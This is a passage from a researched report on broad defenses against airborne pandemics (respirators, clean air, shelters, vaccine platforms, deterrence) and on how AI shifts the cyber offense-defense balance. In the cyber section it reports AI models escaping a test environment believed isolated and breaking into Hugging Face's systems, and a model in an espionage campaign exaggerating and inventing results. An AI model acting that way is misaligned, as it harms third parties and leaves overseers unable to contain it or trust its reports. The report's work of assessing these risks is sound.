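An alarm about a new disease saves lives only if people can protect themselves before a vaccine or drug exists. Most stockpiled medicines work against one pathogen or a few related ones. Respirators and air filters stop particles regardless of which pathogen they carry, so they should also work against a pathogen nobody has thought of. They therefore provide overarching protection, covering all airborne pathogens at once as an intelligence service covers all sites.

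### Why a list of threats fails

The usual way to prepare is to list the dangerous viruses, bacteria and fungi, rank them by risk, and develop a vaccine or drug for each. This works fairly well for natural outbreaks, because most come from pathogen families that scientists already know. But an attacker who can see the list can choose a pathogen that isn't on it, or alter a listed one until the stockpiled drug stops working, much as an attacker can avoid a guarded building and choose another.

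Advocates of general protection base their four "pillars" of defense on what all pathogens have in common. A pathogen has to enter the body to do harm. To cause a catastrophe, it also has to spread widely and make people ill, which gives defenders something to detect. The pillars are protective equipment, buildings that block or kill pathogens, early-warning systems that can spot an unknown agent, and vaccines and drugs designed quickly once the threat appears. Only the vaccines and drugs depend on knowing the pathogen. The advocates think the other three pillars could be widespread by the end of 2027 for less than $1 billion.

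The argument is mainly about the lungs. People can boil water, cook food and wash their hands, but they can't stop breathing for more than a few minutes, and the lungs expose a very large surface to the air. Wealthy countries have nearly eliminated waterborne epidemics, but respiratory diseases still cause pandemics there.

HIV is the main exception. It has killed more than 40 million people, and respirators would not have stopped it because it does not spread through the air. But diseases that spread through sex or blood usually spread more slowly, which leaves more time for testing, drugs and changes in behavior.

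### Respirators for essential workers

The advocates prefer the elastomeric half-mask respirator, a reusable rubber or silicone mask with replaceable filters. It costs far less than powered equipment and protects much better than a disposable mask. A device's protection factor is the number by which it divides the particles the wearer would otherwise breathe in, so a factor of 100 removes 99% of them.

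| Equipment | Typical protection factor when worn properly | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Surgical mask | under 10 | $0.05–$0.10 |
| Disposable N95 mask | 10–100 | $0.50–$1 |
| Reusable half-mask respirator | 100–1,000 or more | $20–$80 |
| Powered respirator, with a fan that supplies filtered air | about 10,000 | $600–$2,500 |
| Sealed suit with its own air supply | about 1 million | $2,000–$10,000 |

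Estimates of how many Americans would have to leave home to keep power, water, food and hospitals running range from 12 million to 45 million. One reusable respirator for each would cost between $240 million and $3.6 billion. Advocates also suggest that 30 million respirators could cost less than $500 million. That is under $17 each, which is below the usual price range and leaves nothing for storage or delivery. Some overseas manufacturers, however, claim to sell them for under $5.

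If an infected person and someone else in the same room both wear respirators with a protection factor of 100, the infected person releases a hundredth of the particles and the other person inhales a hundredth of those, so exposure falls 10,000-fold. The infected person's respirator must filter exhaled air, which many models release unfiltered through a valve.

The advocates estimate that a person with measles in a typical workplace can infect at most about one other person every four minutes. With 10,000-fold protection, that becomes one every 40,000 minutes, or about 83 eight-hour shifts. An infected worker would normally be too sick to work long before then. A disease more contagious than measles may be possible, but the number of particles people exhale limits how contagious it could be.

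### Keeping half the workforce healthy for 130 days

Patel and colleagues, whose silent scenario set the sequencing requirement described earlier, also calculated what equipment the United States would need in a fast outbreak. They assume a new airborne disease that kills everyone it infects. They aren't confident that such a pathogen is possible, but equipment that works against it should also work against milder ones. They aim to keep at least half of about 16 million vital workers from falling ill before a vaccine arrives.

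The calculation assumes that infections double every 3.43 days even under a strict lockdown, the rate estimated for China's Hubei province after it locked down its largest cities in January 2020. Going from one infected worker to 8 million, half the workforce, takes about 23 doublings, or 79 days. The vaccine would arrive 130 days after the first death, so workers need some other protection for at least 51 days. If the outbreak began with 1,000 infected workers instead of one, half the workforce would be infected by about day 45.

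Equipment can close this gap without stopping transmission completely. In the same simple model, lengthening the doubling time from 3.43 days to 5.7 would also keep half the workforce healthy until day 130.

To work out how much protection each worker needs, they model particles building up in a room until clean air removes them as fast as infected people breathe them out. Their requirement is:

*Pᵢ* × *Pₒ* × λ ≥ 100,000 per hour

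*Pᵢ* is the protection factor for the air a worker breathes in, and *Pₒ* is the factor for the air an infected person breathes out. λ is the number of air changes per hour, or their equivalent. One air change removes 63% of the particles in an hour, and 2.5 remove 92%.

The figure of 100,000 comes from assuming that an infected person exhales 10,000 infectious particles an hour, that a single particle can cause infection, and that none die on their own. The remaining factor of 10 accounts for crowding, breathing and hours worked. This factor covers an emergency responder who spends 100 hours with one infected person per 10 cubic meters of air, or a hospital worker who spends 1,000 hours with one per 100 cubic meters.

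Government researchers measured an average inward protection factor of about 200 for some reusable respirators during simulated work. Patel and colleagues assume that models without a valve would protect equally well outward. With a factor of 200 in both directions, the room needs 2.5 air changes an hour. But American workplace regulators assign the same type of respirator a factor of only 10, which they expect nearly all wearers to reach.

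| Protection factor in each direction | Combined protection | Air changes per hour needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 50 | 2,500 | 40 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 10 |
| 200 | 40,000 | 2.5 |
| 500 | 250,000 | 0.4 |

If respirators had a protection factor of 10, no building could meet the clean-air requirement. At 100, the figure that the four-pillars argument relies on, a workplace would need about as much clean air as a hospital isolation room. The plan therefore depends heavily on how well respirators fit ordinary workers.

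The requirement of 2.5 air changes an hour is also slightly too lenient for the workers most at risk. Each of them could still inhale an average of one infectious particle over the outbreak. If particles reach people at random, 63% of these workers would inhale at least one. Limiting that share to half would take about 3.6 air changes an hour. Most workers face much less exposure, so 2.5 probably still meets the goal for the workforce as a whole.

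Buying 16 million respirators within a year would cost about $800 million, at $50 each because factories would have to expand quickly. Portable air cleaners would add about $1 billion. The vital workplaces hold roughly 4.8 billion cubic meters of air if each worker has 100 square meters of floor space and a 3-meter ceiling. Filtering that volume 2.5 times an hour would take about 10 million cheap air cleaners of a type researchers built from a box fan. Spreading the purchases over several years would halve both costs. These figures exclude storage and replacing expired stock.

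As in the silent scenario, Patel and colleagues assume a near-ideal social response. In their model, only vital workers meet anyone outside their household. No worker stays home out of fear or to care for relatives, and workers take off their respirators indoors only at home. But a federal pandemic plan projects that up to 40% of workers could be absent in an extreme pandemic.

Taking a respirator off even briefly greatly reduces its protection. If a worker whose respirator has a protection factor of 200 takes it off for 24 minutes of an eight-hour shift in contaminated air (5% of the time), the average factor falls to about 18. Even five minutes cuts it to about 65. The National Academies' *Frameworks for Protecting Workers and the Public from Inhalation Hazards* (2022) found that researchers know much more about fit and filtration than about how well respirators protect people in real use.

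Patel and colleagues propose measuring this by giving respirators to randomly chosen, untrained workers. They would also supply some isolated military barracks with respirators and clean air, and compare rates of influenza and COVID-19 with those in unprotected barracks. If the protected barracks had outbreaks anyway, the plan would need rethinking. Success would be weaker evidence than failure, because seasonal viruses are much less contagious than the one in the scenario.

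### Delivery within a day

The advocates want most of the world's critical workers to have a respirator within 24 hours of an emergency. Central stockpiles make that difficult. The US stockpile sends supplies to the states, which then decide who gets them, and trucks, drivers and warehouse staff may be in short supply in a pandemic. The military's logistics agency has a national distribution network that could help, but it would have to deliver to everyone at once, unlike relief agencies after a hurricane.

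Keeping the respirators at workplaces avoids most of this. The Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators* proposes that employers who receive federal emergency-preparedness money keep a respirator for each critical worker. Each takes up about as much space as a large coffee mug, so a workplace with fewer than 50 employees could store its whole supply in a cardboard box. Workers could also use the respirators during wildfires or flu outbreaks, which would give them practice wearing them.

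Disposable masks would run out quickly. In 2022 the national stockpile held about 540 million N95 masks, enough to give 50 million essential workers one a day for about ten days. During the 2009 influenza pandemic the stockpile distributed more than 85.1 million, according to the National Academies, which would be fewer than two for each of 50 million workers. A reusable respirator can last through thousands of shifts, and an equivalent supply takes up about 1.5% of the warehouse space that disposable masks need.

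Stockpiled equipment also expires. Facepieces often last ten years in storage and filters about five, so a cache of 16 million respirators needs about 3.2 million new sets of filters every year. The Federation of American Scientists puts the cost to employers at around $3 per worker per year, or about $48 million for 16 million people. This is a small amount, but governments tend to cut such spending after a crisis. Many states began discarding protective equipment bought in 2020 as it expired.

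Patel and colleagues know of no evidence that the United States has enough respirators that filter exhaled air. Federal agencies bought about 2.7 million reusable respirators in 2023 and 2024, roughly one for every six vital workers.

Fit testing, which checks whether air leaks around the edge of the mask, could also cause delays. Patel and colleagues recommend buying enough equipment to test 16 million workers in a week. At 15 minutes per test, this would take more than 70,000 testers working eight-hour days. Employers must normally also arrange medical evaluations before handing out respirators, so the Federation of American Scientists wants regulators to announce in advance when they would relax those rules. Some models fit most people on the first try, but a beard can break the seal. Workers who can't wear a half-mask could use powered respirators, which cost much more and can be loud.

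Nobody is responsible for equipping people outside workplaces with respirators. American respirator rules cover use at work, and the National Academies found no structure for meeting the public's needs. Under the advocates' plan, most of the public would stay at home and depend on deliveries by protected workers.

### Cleaning the air

Air cleaning protects people whether or not they cooperate. A portable cleaner uses a fan to push room air through a filter that traps particles. The cheap design in the cost estimate delivers about 1,200 cubic meters of clean air an hour.

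Germicidal ultraviolet light damages a pathogen's genetic material so that it can't reproduce. Traditional lamps can injure eyes and skin, so installers mount them high on the walls and aim them across the top of the room, above people's heads. Warm air carries particles up into the beam. Newer lamps emit a shorter wavelength, called far-UVC, which barely penetrates skin or the surface of the eye, so they can shine on people directly. These lamps produce small amounts of ozone, and long-term safety studies are still limited.

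In a test published in 2022, researchers released bacteria continuously into a room-sized chamber. Far-UVC lamps cut the number in the air by about 98%, equivalent to 184 air changes an hour and far above Patel and colleagues' requirement of 2.5. In hospital experiments in Peru and South Africa, upper-room ultraviolet light prevented roughly 70% to 80% of infections in guinea pigs that breathed air from tuberculosis wards.

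Trials in people have been less encouraging. The engineer William Wells installed ultraviolet lamps in schools near Philadelphia, and during a 1941 measles epidemic far fewer children caught the disease in classrooms with lamps than in those without. Later trials in New York State and England found little or no overall benefit, probably because children also infected one another on school buses and at home. A randomized trial in four Australian nursing homes, published in 2025, found about 9% fewer respiratory infections with ultraviolet devices, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Researchers at the University of East Anglia reviewed studies of air treatment in 2023 and found no strong evidence that it prevents infections in real buildings.

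The devices may still kill pathogens, but they treat the air only in some rooms, and people also catch diseases in other rooms or at very close range. The gain also depends on how clean the air already is. Adding 2.5 air changes per hour cuts the particles by 71% in a room that has one, but by only 29% in a room that has six.

### Layers against a measles-like disease

Advocates of clean indoor air have estimated that treating the air of public buildings could cut transmission of a measles-like disease by 68%. This is possible but requires optimistic assumptions, for example that 85% of transmission happens in public buildings and that clean air prevents 80% of it there (0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68). The human trials since 1941 have not shown a reduction close to that size.

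Reducing exposure also prevents a smaller share of infections when a disease is very contagious. Suppose an unprotected person in a classroom would inhale three infectious doses on average, which gives a 95% chance of infection. Removing 80% of the particles leaves 0.6 doses and a 45% chance, so the risk falls by only about half. If the person would have inhaled a tenth of a dose, removing 80% of the particles reduces the risk by nearly 80%.

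Even if the 68% estimate is right, a cut that size wouldn't stop a measles outbreak where nobody is immune. One person with measles infects about 15 others in such a population, so 68% less transmission would leave a reproduction number of about 4.8 (15 × 0.32), and the outbreak would still grow quickly. Getting the number below 1 takes a cut of more than 93%. Perfectly clean air in every public building couldn't achieve that if 15% of transmission happened elsewhere, because that part alone would leave a reproduction number of 2.25. A 68% cut would be just enough for a disease with a reproduction number of 3.

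Combining measures works much better. A second measure as strong as the first would lower the reproduction number from 4.8 to about 1.5, and a third would lower it to 0.5. Respirators at work, isolation of the sick and partial immunity from a vaccine could each contribute. The calculation assumes the measures work independently. If the same tenth of all transmission escapes every measure, the reproduction number can't fall below 1.5, no matter how many are added.

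According to a workshop summary from CGSR (2026), a security research center at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, the technologies needed for strong defense and deterrence are now largely available. But governments have not yet combined them into a layered system.

### A pathogen in the outdoor air

Isolation and respirators at work are enough only if people are the source of infection, so that an empty room or a private home is safe. In Patel and colleagues' saturating scenario, a pathogen grows in soil and water until, within a year of its release, it is present in outdoor air everywhere. One hypothetical cause is mirror bacteria, microbes built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules. Nobody has made one, and many of the scientists who could have done so have urged that nobody try.

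In this scenario the whole population needs protection for at least a year, because a drug or vaccine would require major innovation. Patel and colleagues assume that outdoor air contains an average of 10,000 infectious particles per cubic meter over that year. A person breathing one cubic meter an hour for 8,760 hours would inhale about 88 million particles. If a single particle can infect, the protection factor has to average about 100 million over the whole year, including time indoors, outdoors, asleep and at work.

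One proposed shelter works like a high-security laboratory in reverse. Fans push air through two high-grade filters in a row and keep the pressure inside higher than outside, so that air leaks only outward. Workers inside wear respirators, and they eat and sleep in smaller filtered tents. The outer building alone would give a protection factor of 200 million, but only if no unfiltered air leaked in. By the proposal's formula, if unfiltered air leaked in at a thousandth of the rate of the filtered supply, the factor would fall to about 2,000.

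Protecting people outdoors is harder still. Patel and colleagues allow 1,460 hours a year outside and say this requires a respirator with a protection factor above 43.8 million. Their formula gives about 14.6 million for that many hours, but a respirator that filters the surrounding air is unlikely to reach either figure. Only a gastight suit with its own air supply might, and they have no estimate of how well such suits perform in practice. They recommend building and testing prototypes before anyone buys shelters in large numbers.

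Cheaper plans would provide much less protection. One goal of the four-pillars program is a guide that would let randomly chosen people convert a building within two weeks, using household or stockpiled materials, to achieve a protection factor between 1,000 and 100,000. That is at least a thousand times too low for the saturating scenario as Patel and colleagues define it. Their figures are deliberately near the worst case, so this protection could be enough if the air held far fewer pathogen particles or if it took more of them to infect someone.

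Disinfectant vapors are another cheap option. Triethylene glycol, an industrial chemical, seems able to kill airborne pathogens at concentrations that are safe to breathe. Estimates of how much indoor space American production could treat range from 3 billion to 180 billion cubic meters. American buildings contain about 90 billion, so nobody yet knows whether there would be enough for all of them.

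### Vaccines and drugs

Stockpiled vaccines suit threats that governments can identify in advance. The United States keeps enough smallpox vaccine for its whole population, which would help in a smallpox attack but in almost no other. Platform technologies reduce this problem by reusing most of the work from one vaccine to the next. An mRNA vaccine carries genetic instructions for one piece of a pathogen, so scientists can adapt it to a new disease by changing the instructions, and factories can make it with the same equipment.

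The international vaccine foundation CEPI proposed the 100 Days Mission, which aims to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of recognizing a new threat. The American version, adopted in 2022, adds 30 days to make enough for everyone. According to *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), mRNA platforms produced the fastest vaccine development in history during the COVID-19 pandemic, but 326 days still passed between the publication of the virus's genome and the first authorization in the West. In Patel and colleagues' simple model, getting half the vital workforce through a 326-day wait would require a doubling time of about 14 days, compared with 5.7 days for a 130-day wait.

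Designing the COVID-19 vaccine took little of that time. The first volunteer received Moderna's mRNA vaccine 65 days after the virus's genome was published, and most of the remaining months went to trials and manufacturing. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues therefore recommend that major hospitals keep trial staff and contracts ready between emergencies, and that the government reserve factory capacity in advance. A 100-day plan would still fail against some pathogens, such as HIV, for which scientists have tried for decades to make an effective vaccine without success.

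In August 2025 the US Department of Health and Human Services began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million, arguing that the vaccines don't protect well enough against respiratory infections. This is a poor reason to abandon the platform for emergencies. COVID-19 vaccines prevented many deaths even when they didn't stop infection, and the main advantage of mRNA vaccines against an unknown disease would be speed. A year later, Sherwood-Randall and colleagues called for sustained federal funding for adaptable vaccine platforms and for prototype vaccines against the most worrying families of viruses.

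Some advocates of general protection go further and suggest that medicine could in principle counter any pathogen. Every self-replicating agent needs complicated machinery to copy itself, and a simple molecule can jam that machinery by sticking to it. Most antibiotics and antiviral drugs work this way. On this view, a defender who could cheaply mass-produce any molecule would have a lasting advantage, because the drugs would be simpler than the pathogen. An attacker could make harmful molecules too, but they wouldn't reproduce, so the harm would stay local, as it does in a chemical attack.

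The idea is a hunch, as its proponents admit. Besides stopping the pathogen, a useful molecule has to spare the patient's own cells, reach the infected tissue and keep working as the pathogen evolves resistance. Even if a suitable molecule exists for every pathogen, people would still need protection until scientists found it and factories made it. Doctors first reported AIDS in 1981, but combinations of drugs that reliably controlled HIV arrived only around 1996. AI could shorten that wait by speeding up discovery.

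### Deterrence by resilience

Sherwood-Randall, President Biden's homeland security adviser, and colleagues at Harvard's Belfer Center argue that good defenses could also prevent attacks. They too think biology favors offense. Threats of retaliation are weak there because investigators may not be able to identify the attacker. They propose making attackers doubt that biological weapons will "succeed, scale, or produce a strategic advantage" by preparing to detect, treat and recover from any outbreak.

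Military theorists traditionally distinguish deterrence by punishment from deterrence by denial, which means convincing an enemy that an attack won't achieve its aims. Resilience is arguably a form of denial that takes effect after a pathogen is released. DiEuliis and Giordano (2026), in *Defining the Palette of Biodeterrence*, argue that denial alone is not enough against biological weapons, because developers can hide their work inside legitimate research and the effects of an attack may be delayed or ambiguous. But respirators and clean air work the same way whoever is responsible, and whether or not there was an attack.

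In terms of Bier's model, resilience lowers the value of every biological target in the country, so it should discourage attackers who weigh costs and benefits. A state hoping to paralyze an opponent probably weighs them. But a group that wants attention might be satisfied with a small outbreak that frightens people, and one that wants mass deaths may not believe that the defenses work. Deterred attackers could turn to chemicals or infrastructure instead, where the harm would usually be smaller.

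Nobody can count the attacks that resilience prevents. The stronger reason to fund it, as with public health in general, is that it also saves lives in natural pandemics.

### How the cap could fail

Respirators and clean air would cap the loss from an airborne outbreak if they kept the reproduction number below 1. They could do this without everyone's cooperation. Suppose a disease has a reproduction number of 15 in a workforce where one worker in ten never wears a respirator. Only a tenth of the people an infected worker meets would be unprotected, so the reproduction number would fall to about 1.5. An outbreak would then infect about 6% of the workforce instead of nearly everyone. If the unprotected tenth spent most of their time together, nearly all of them would catch the disease, but few others would.

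Shared meals are a bigger problem than refusal. If all workers wear respirators but take them off together for a tenth of their contact time, the reproduction number is again 1.5, but this time everyone is exposed. About 58% of the workforce would eventually be infected, which would not meet Patel and colleagues' goal. Staggered breaks, outdoor meals and extra air cleaning in break rooms would cost very little and might help as much as better filters.

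The worst failures would affect many places at once. A common-cause failure, such as a late alarm, empty stockpiles or widespread distrust of the government, would defeat respirators, isolation and air cleaning together. Fear would be greatest in the deadliest outbreaks, and it might persuade more people to wear respirators or keep so many at home that power and food deliveries stopped. As in the earlier worked example, a cap that fails mainly in the largest events is worth little more than no cap, so exercises need to test severe scenarios as well as ordinary ones.

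Most countries would have no cap. If the rest of the world needs essential workers in the same proportion as the United States, covering them all would take between 290 million and 1.1 billion respirators, which would cost $7 billion to $27 billion at $25 each. Poorer countries would probably get them last, as they did with COVID-19 vaccines. By the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. Shelters are even less equally distributed. Switzerland has places for its whole population and Finland for most of its people, but the two countries together have only about 0.2% of the world's population.

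A contagious pathogen released where nobody has respirators will eventually reach countries that have them. Those countries can protect their workers for months, and islands can also close their borders. New Zealand did so in 2020 and 2021 and recorded fewer deaths than in normal years. But neither measure helps the places where the disease is spreading. Rich countries that want to limit deaths worldwide would have to pay for equipment abroad before an outbreak, when it is cheapest and there is time to deliver it.

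## What AI adds to defense

A company that fixes a software flaw once can send the fix to every customer at little extra cost, whereas respirators, spare transformers and antidotes cost more for each additional person they protect. Researchers have also tested AI more thoroughly on software attack and defense than on any other kind. Software is therefore the best place to find out whether AI can help a defender who has too much to protect.

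### Finding and fixing flaws

In August 2025 DARPA, the American military's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. The organizers planted flaws in widely used open-source programs. By DARPA's count, the seven finalists found 54 of the planted flaws, repaired 43, and also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. Google had already used an AI system called Big Sleep to find a flaw in SQLite, a common database program, that human reviewers had missed. Murphy and Stone note in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* that developers fixed the flaw before the faulty version reached the public.

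The number of software flaws found with AI rose sharply in 2026. In April, the AI company Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave a group of large American firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model far better than its predecessors at finding and exploiting flaws. Participants had found more than 129,000 verified flaws by July, according to the Times Leader editorial *Fears of an AI cyber apocalypse are a bit premature*.

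*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) measures how early access affected the first participants. It compares them mainly with Chinese technology firms, because Anthropic doesn't offer its models in China. Relative to those firms, the participants more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed and fixed flaws as quickly as before. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two-thirds, from 1.4% to roughly 0.5%.

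That drop reflects more disclosures, since the number of exploited flaws didn't change. If a company discloses twice as many flaws and attackers exploit as many as before, the exploited share falls from 1.4% to 0.7% without anyone preventing an attack. The result does ease the worry that disclosing more flaws would show attackers where to look, since Mosk found no sign that they exploited the additional ones. But it is weak evidence that AI took away flaws attackers would have used. Google's researchers found that hackers had exploited only about 0.2% of the flaws disclosed in the first half of 2026, Times Leader reports, so a defender can fix hundreds without fixing one that attackers would have used. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, defenders gain when both sides search hard enough to find the same flaws, but the overlap still seems to be small.

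Companies outside the program may have benefited too. Independent researchers, who earn rewards for reporting flaws, had no access to the model and had to compete with it. Those who had worked only on the participants' software reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in other companies' software. This displacement helps the defender, since the extra human effort went to software the model hadn't searched.

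In October 2026, OpenAI used an unreleased model to search for security flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. The Indian Express' *OpenAI says its AI pipeline found, patched 948 Linux security flaws* (2026) reports that the system flagged 2,308 possible flaws and reproduced 1,724 of them. For 948, it built a working attack that would give an ordinary user full control of the computer. The run cost about $1.2 million, or roughly $1,280 per working attack. AI also wrote repairs, which human researchers reviewed before sending them to the Linux developers.

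These are the company's own figures, and it isn't clear how many of the repairs the developers have adopted. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) cites one report that all the flaws had been patched and another that OpenAI had only prepared patches. Linux creator Linus Torvalds wrote in November that fixes were arriving faster than new reports, which he said "sounds lovely if true," according to ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel*.

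### What the same models do for attackers

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, measures how well models can carry out cyberattacks. In April 2026 the model Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in three of ten attempts. AISI then built Zero Energy, a simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. In December it reported that two OpenAI models had taken control of the network's research section in every run they completed, 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168 (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026).

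OpenAI also makes models specifically for security work. In November it announced GPT-6 Cyber, which it says outperforms GPT-6 Astra on most cybersecurity tasks. The Vanguard USA reports that OpenAI first offered the model to a limited number of customers who test defenses by attacking them.

AISI's test was easier than a real attack in several ways. The researchers had switched off the models' safeguards, and a configuration mistake let the models reach protected internal systems from the start. Some standard Windows protections were off because they didn't work well in the simulation. Most importantly, nobody was monitoring the network for intruders, and Lohn's delay strategy depends on that monitoring. The test can therefore show that the models get through the layers of defense, but not whether the attack would have succeeded against a monitored network.

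According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (2026), the deputy technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organization, or that it could evade a capable security team. But he added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

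Attackers outside the laboratory have begun to automate too. In November 2026 Google described a system, found on an unsecured server, that broke into websites around the clock without human approval. Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* explains that the system compared programs before and after a security update, because the changed lines show where the flaw was. It then attacked sites still running the old version.

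AI makes slow updating more dangerous by helping attackers turn updates into attacks faster. Releasing a fix protects customers who install it quickly but can harm those who don't. If a company installs updates 45 days after their release and attackers need 30 days to turn an update into an attack, the company is vulnerable for 15 days. If AI cuts the attackers' work to one day, the company is vulnerable for 44 days, nearly three times as long.

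### Does AI favor the attacker?

CNAS says that AI has so far helped defenders on balance by letting them monitor large systems and respond quickly, but gives three reasons why newer models might favor attackers.

The first is the cost of inference, the computing needed to run a trained model. The most capable systems increasingly rely on long runs. Defenders might not be able to afford long runs for everything they have to protect, while an attacker can pay for one against a single promising target.

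The Linux figures weaken this argument for software that many people share. If a million organizations use Linux, OpenAI's search cost about $1.20 for each of them, and it doesn't have to be repeated for every user. The argument is stronger for private networks, which all differ and must be tested separately. At $168 a run, a company could test itself every week for about $8,700 a year. A large company would hardly notice that expense, but a small clinic might, and it would still have to pay someone to fix what the tests found. With the same money, an attacker could try 52 different companies once each.

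The cost of any given task is also falling. In AISI's test, GPT-6 Astra cost a median of $429 per success, and its successor cost $168. This doesn't refute CNAS's concern, which is about the best model available at any moment, but so far the price of running models seems to be a smaller obstacle for defenders than repairing the flaws the models find.

AI could also carry out an entire attack without people. Cyberattacks played a modest role in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, partly because sophisticated ones take months of planning and thousands of hours of labor, which makes them hard to time with military operations. If AI removed that delay, an attacker could more easily strike several power grids or hospitals at once, and simultaneous damage overwhelms repair crews.

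The third is unreliable AI. CNAS expects it to hurt defenders more, because attackers often don't mind failures or collateral damage. The record so far is mixed. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes an espionage campaign, disclosed by Anthropic in 2025, in which AI did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work against about 30 organizations. The model exaggerated its findings and invented some results, so the attackers had to check its work by hand. But in July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a security test got out of what the company believed was an isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI software. Their operators had reduced the safeguards for the test, a risk in developing defensive tools as well as offensive ones.

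In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn collected nine arguments that offense has the advantage and nine that defense does, and concluded that no single answer covers them all. A software company with a large security team and a water utility with one technician will probably get opposite results from the same technology.

### Organizations that can't absorb the help

In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Murphy and Stone use the term "trailing-edge" for organizations like that utility, which depend on old software, have few security staff and install updates late. Such organizations are common. In a 2025 British government survey, only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor authentication, and 19% had given any staff cybersecurity training in the past year.

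Murphy and Stone argue that this neglect may have been reasonable. Skilled attackers were scarce and had more vulnerable targets than they could handle, so a small company could expect them to leave it alone. Cheaper attacks change this. Suppose breaking into a small company earns $50,000 one time in ten, or $5,000 per attempt on average. If each attempt takes $20,000 worth of skilled labor, the attack loses money. If AI lowers that cost to $500, the attack becomes profitable even though the company's defenses are as good as before. AI therefore adds to the coverage problem by making more targets worth attacking.

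Better tools for finding flaws don't help these organizations much, because they already have more known flaws than they fix. A study cited by Times Leader found that companies fully repaired only 26% of the flaws that attackers were known to be using in 2025. Many organizations still take 30 to 60 days to repair critical flaws. Mosk could observe when vendors published fixes but not when customers installed them, so even his favorable results are weak evidence about the security of software in use.

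The NCSC now advises organizations to fix flaws within hours and to disconnect old systems that they can't update or monitor. A company can disconnect a forgotten web server, but a power plant can't disconnect the computer that runs its turbines. In November OpenAI and the network company Cisco released a tool that may help protect systems that have to stay connected. It uses AI to write temporary protections that block an attack before a permanent repair is ready, without interrupting service, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI and Cisco Unveil AI-Assisted Linux Security Tool to Block Exploits* (2026). The tool works only on Linux, and someone still has to install it.

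Automatic updates avoid much of this problem. A vendor that installs its own fixes protects every customer at once, including those with no security staff. Automatic updating is an old technology, but AI makes it more valuable by shortening the time that customers can safely wait to install a fix. Basic precautions can also still help a lot. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the AI-run campaigns seen so far used familiar weaknesses such as outdated software and default passwords.

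### From software to physical defenses

AI has greatly reduced the work of finding a software flaw and writing a fix, and the slow step is now getting people to install it. For physical defenses, the slow steps make up a much larger share of the total work.

| Defense | What AI could speed up | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Outbreak detection | Sorting sequence data and explaining odd results | Collecting, shipping and sequencing samples, and deciding to act |
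| Vaccines | Choosing and improving a design | Trials, production and vaccination |
| Power grids | Planning which areas to reconnect first | Building transformers and moving crews |
| Nerve agent antidotes | Finding candidate drugs for new agents | Testing them and reaching victims within minutes |
| Respirators | Planning stocks and deliveries | Making them, fitting them and wearing them all day |

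The first Western COVID-19 vaccine was authorized 326 days after the virus's genome was published, and only 65 of those days came before the first volunteer was injected. If AI had eliminated that first stage, authorization would still have taken 261 days. In Patel and colleagues' model, keeping half the vital workforce healthy for 261 days requires infections to double no faster than every 11 days, compared with every 14 for the full 326. That helps, but halving the 261 days after the first injection would save twice as much time. AI might also shorten that stage by picking designs less likely to fail in trials and by analyzing results sooner, but it can't speed up the appearance of a side effect that takes six weeks to develop.

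The value of a day saved also depends on when in the outbreak it comes. If infections double every three days, acting nine days sooner cuts the number of people infected at that point by about 88%. Once respirators and isolation have slowed the doubling time to 12 days, the same nine days cut it by about 40%. AI that reads sequence data could therefore save more lives than AI that designs vaccines, even if it saves fewer days, provided officials act on the result.

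Planning can't replace missing equipment either. In the earlier example, attackers disable two transformers a month and each replacement takes a year, so an average of 24 are out of service. If AI planning got each replacement delivered a week sooner, the average would fall only to about 23.5. AI would probably do more good by working out how to supply the most people through the remaining lines, as Berlin's engineers did when they fed streets from other parts of the grid.

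Scharfman and Strahle (2026), in *Biosecurity Strategy*, conclude that AI speeds up biological offense much more than defense, because physical defenses don't improve as fast as computing. But attackers also have to work in the physical world. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, review the evidence on how much AI helps people with little training. In a randomized study of 153 novices, access to mid-2025 AI models didn't significantly improve their ability to complete laboratory tasks. In a 2026 study of computer-based tasks, novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. Some researchers argue that the laboratory studies understate the danger, and newer models may help more.

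The difficulty of physical work currently protects everyone by making biological attacks rarer, but it stops helping once an attack succeeds. The attacker has to do the physical work only once because a contagious pathogen copies itself, while defenders have to manufacture millions of masks and doses.

### Is it easier to check than to create?

Some hopes for defensive AI depend on the idea that verifying something is usually easier than creating it. A completed crossword takes much less time to check than to solve. If the same is true of threats, a defender's AI could reliably catch what an attacker's AI produces, even if the attacker's AI is somewhat more capable.

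One way software fits this idea well is that suspected flaws can be tested automatically. OpenAI's system tested each suspected flaw in the Linux kernel by trying to trigger it on an isolated computer. About a quarter of the 2,308 failed the test, so human reviewers never had to read those reports. An automatic test also makes an unreliable model useful, since its mistakes take up little of the reviewers' time.

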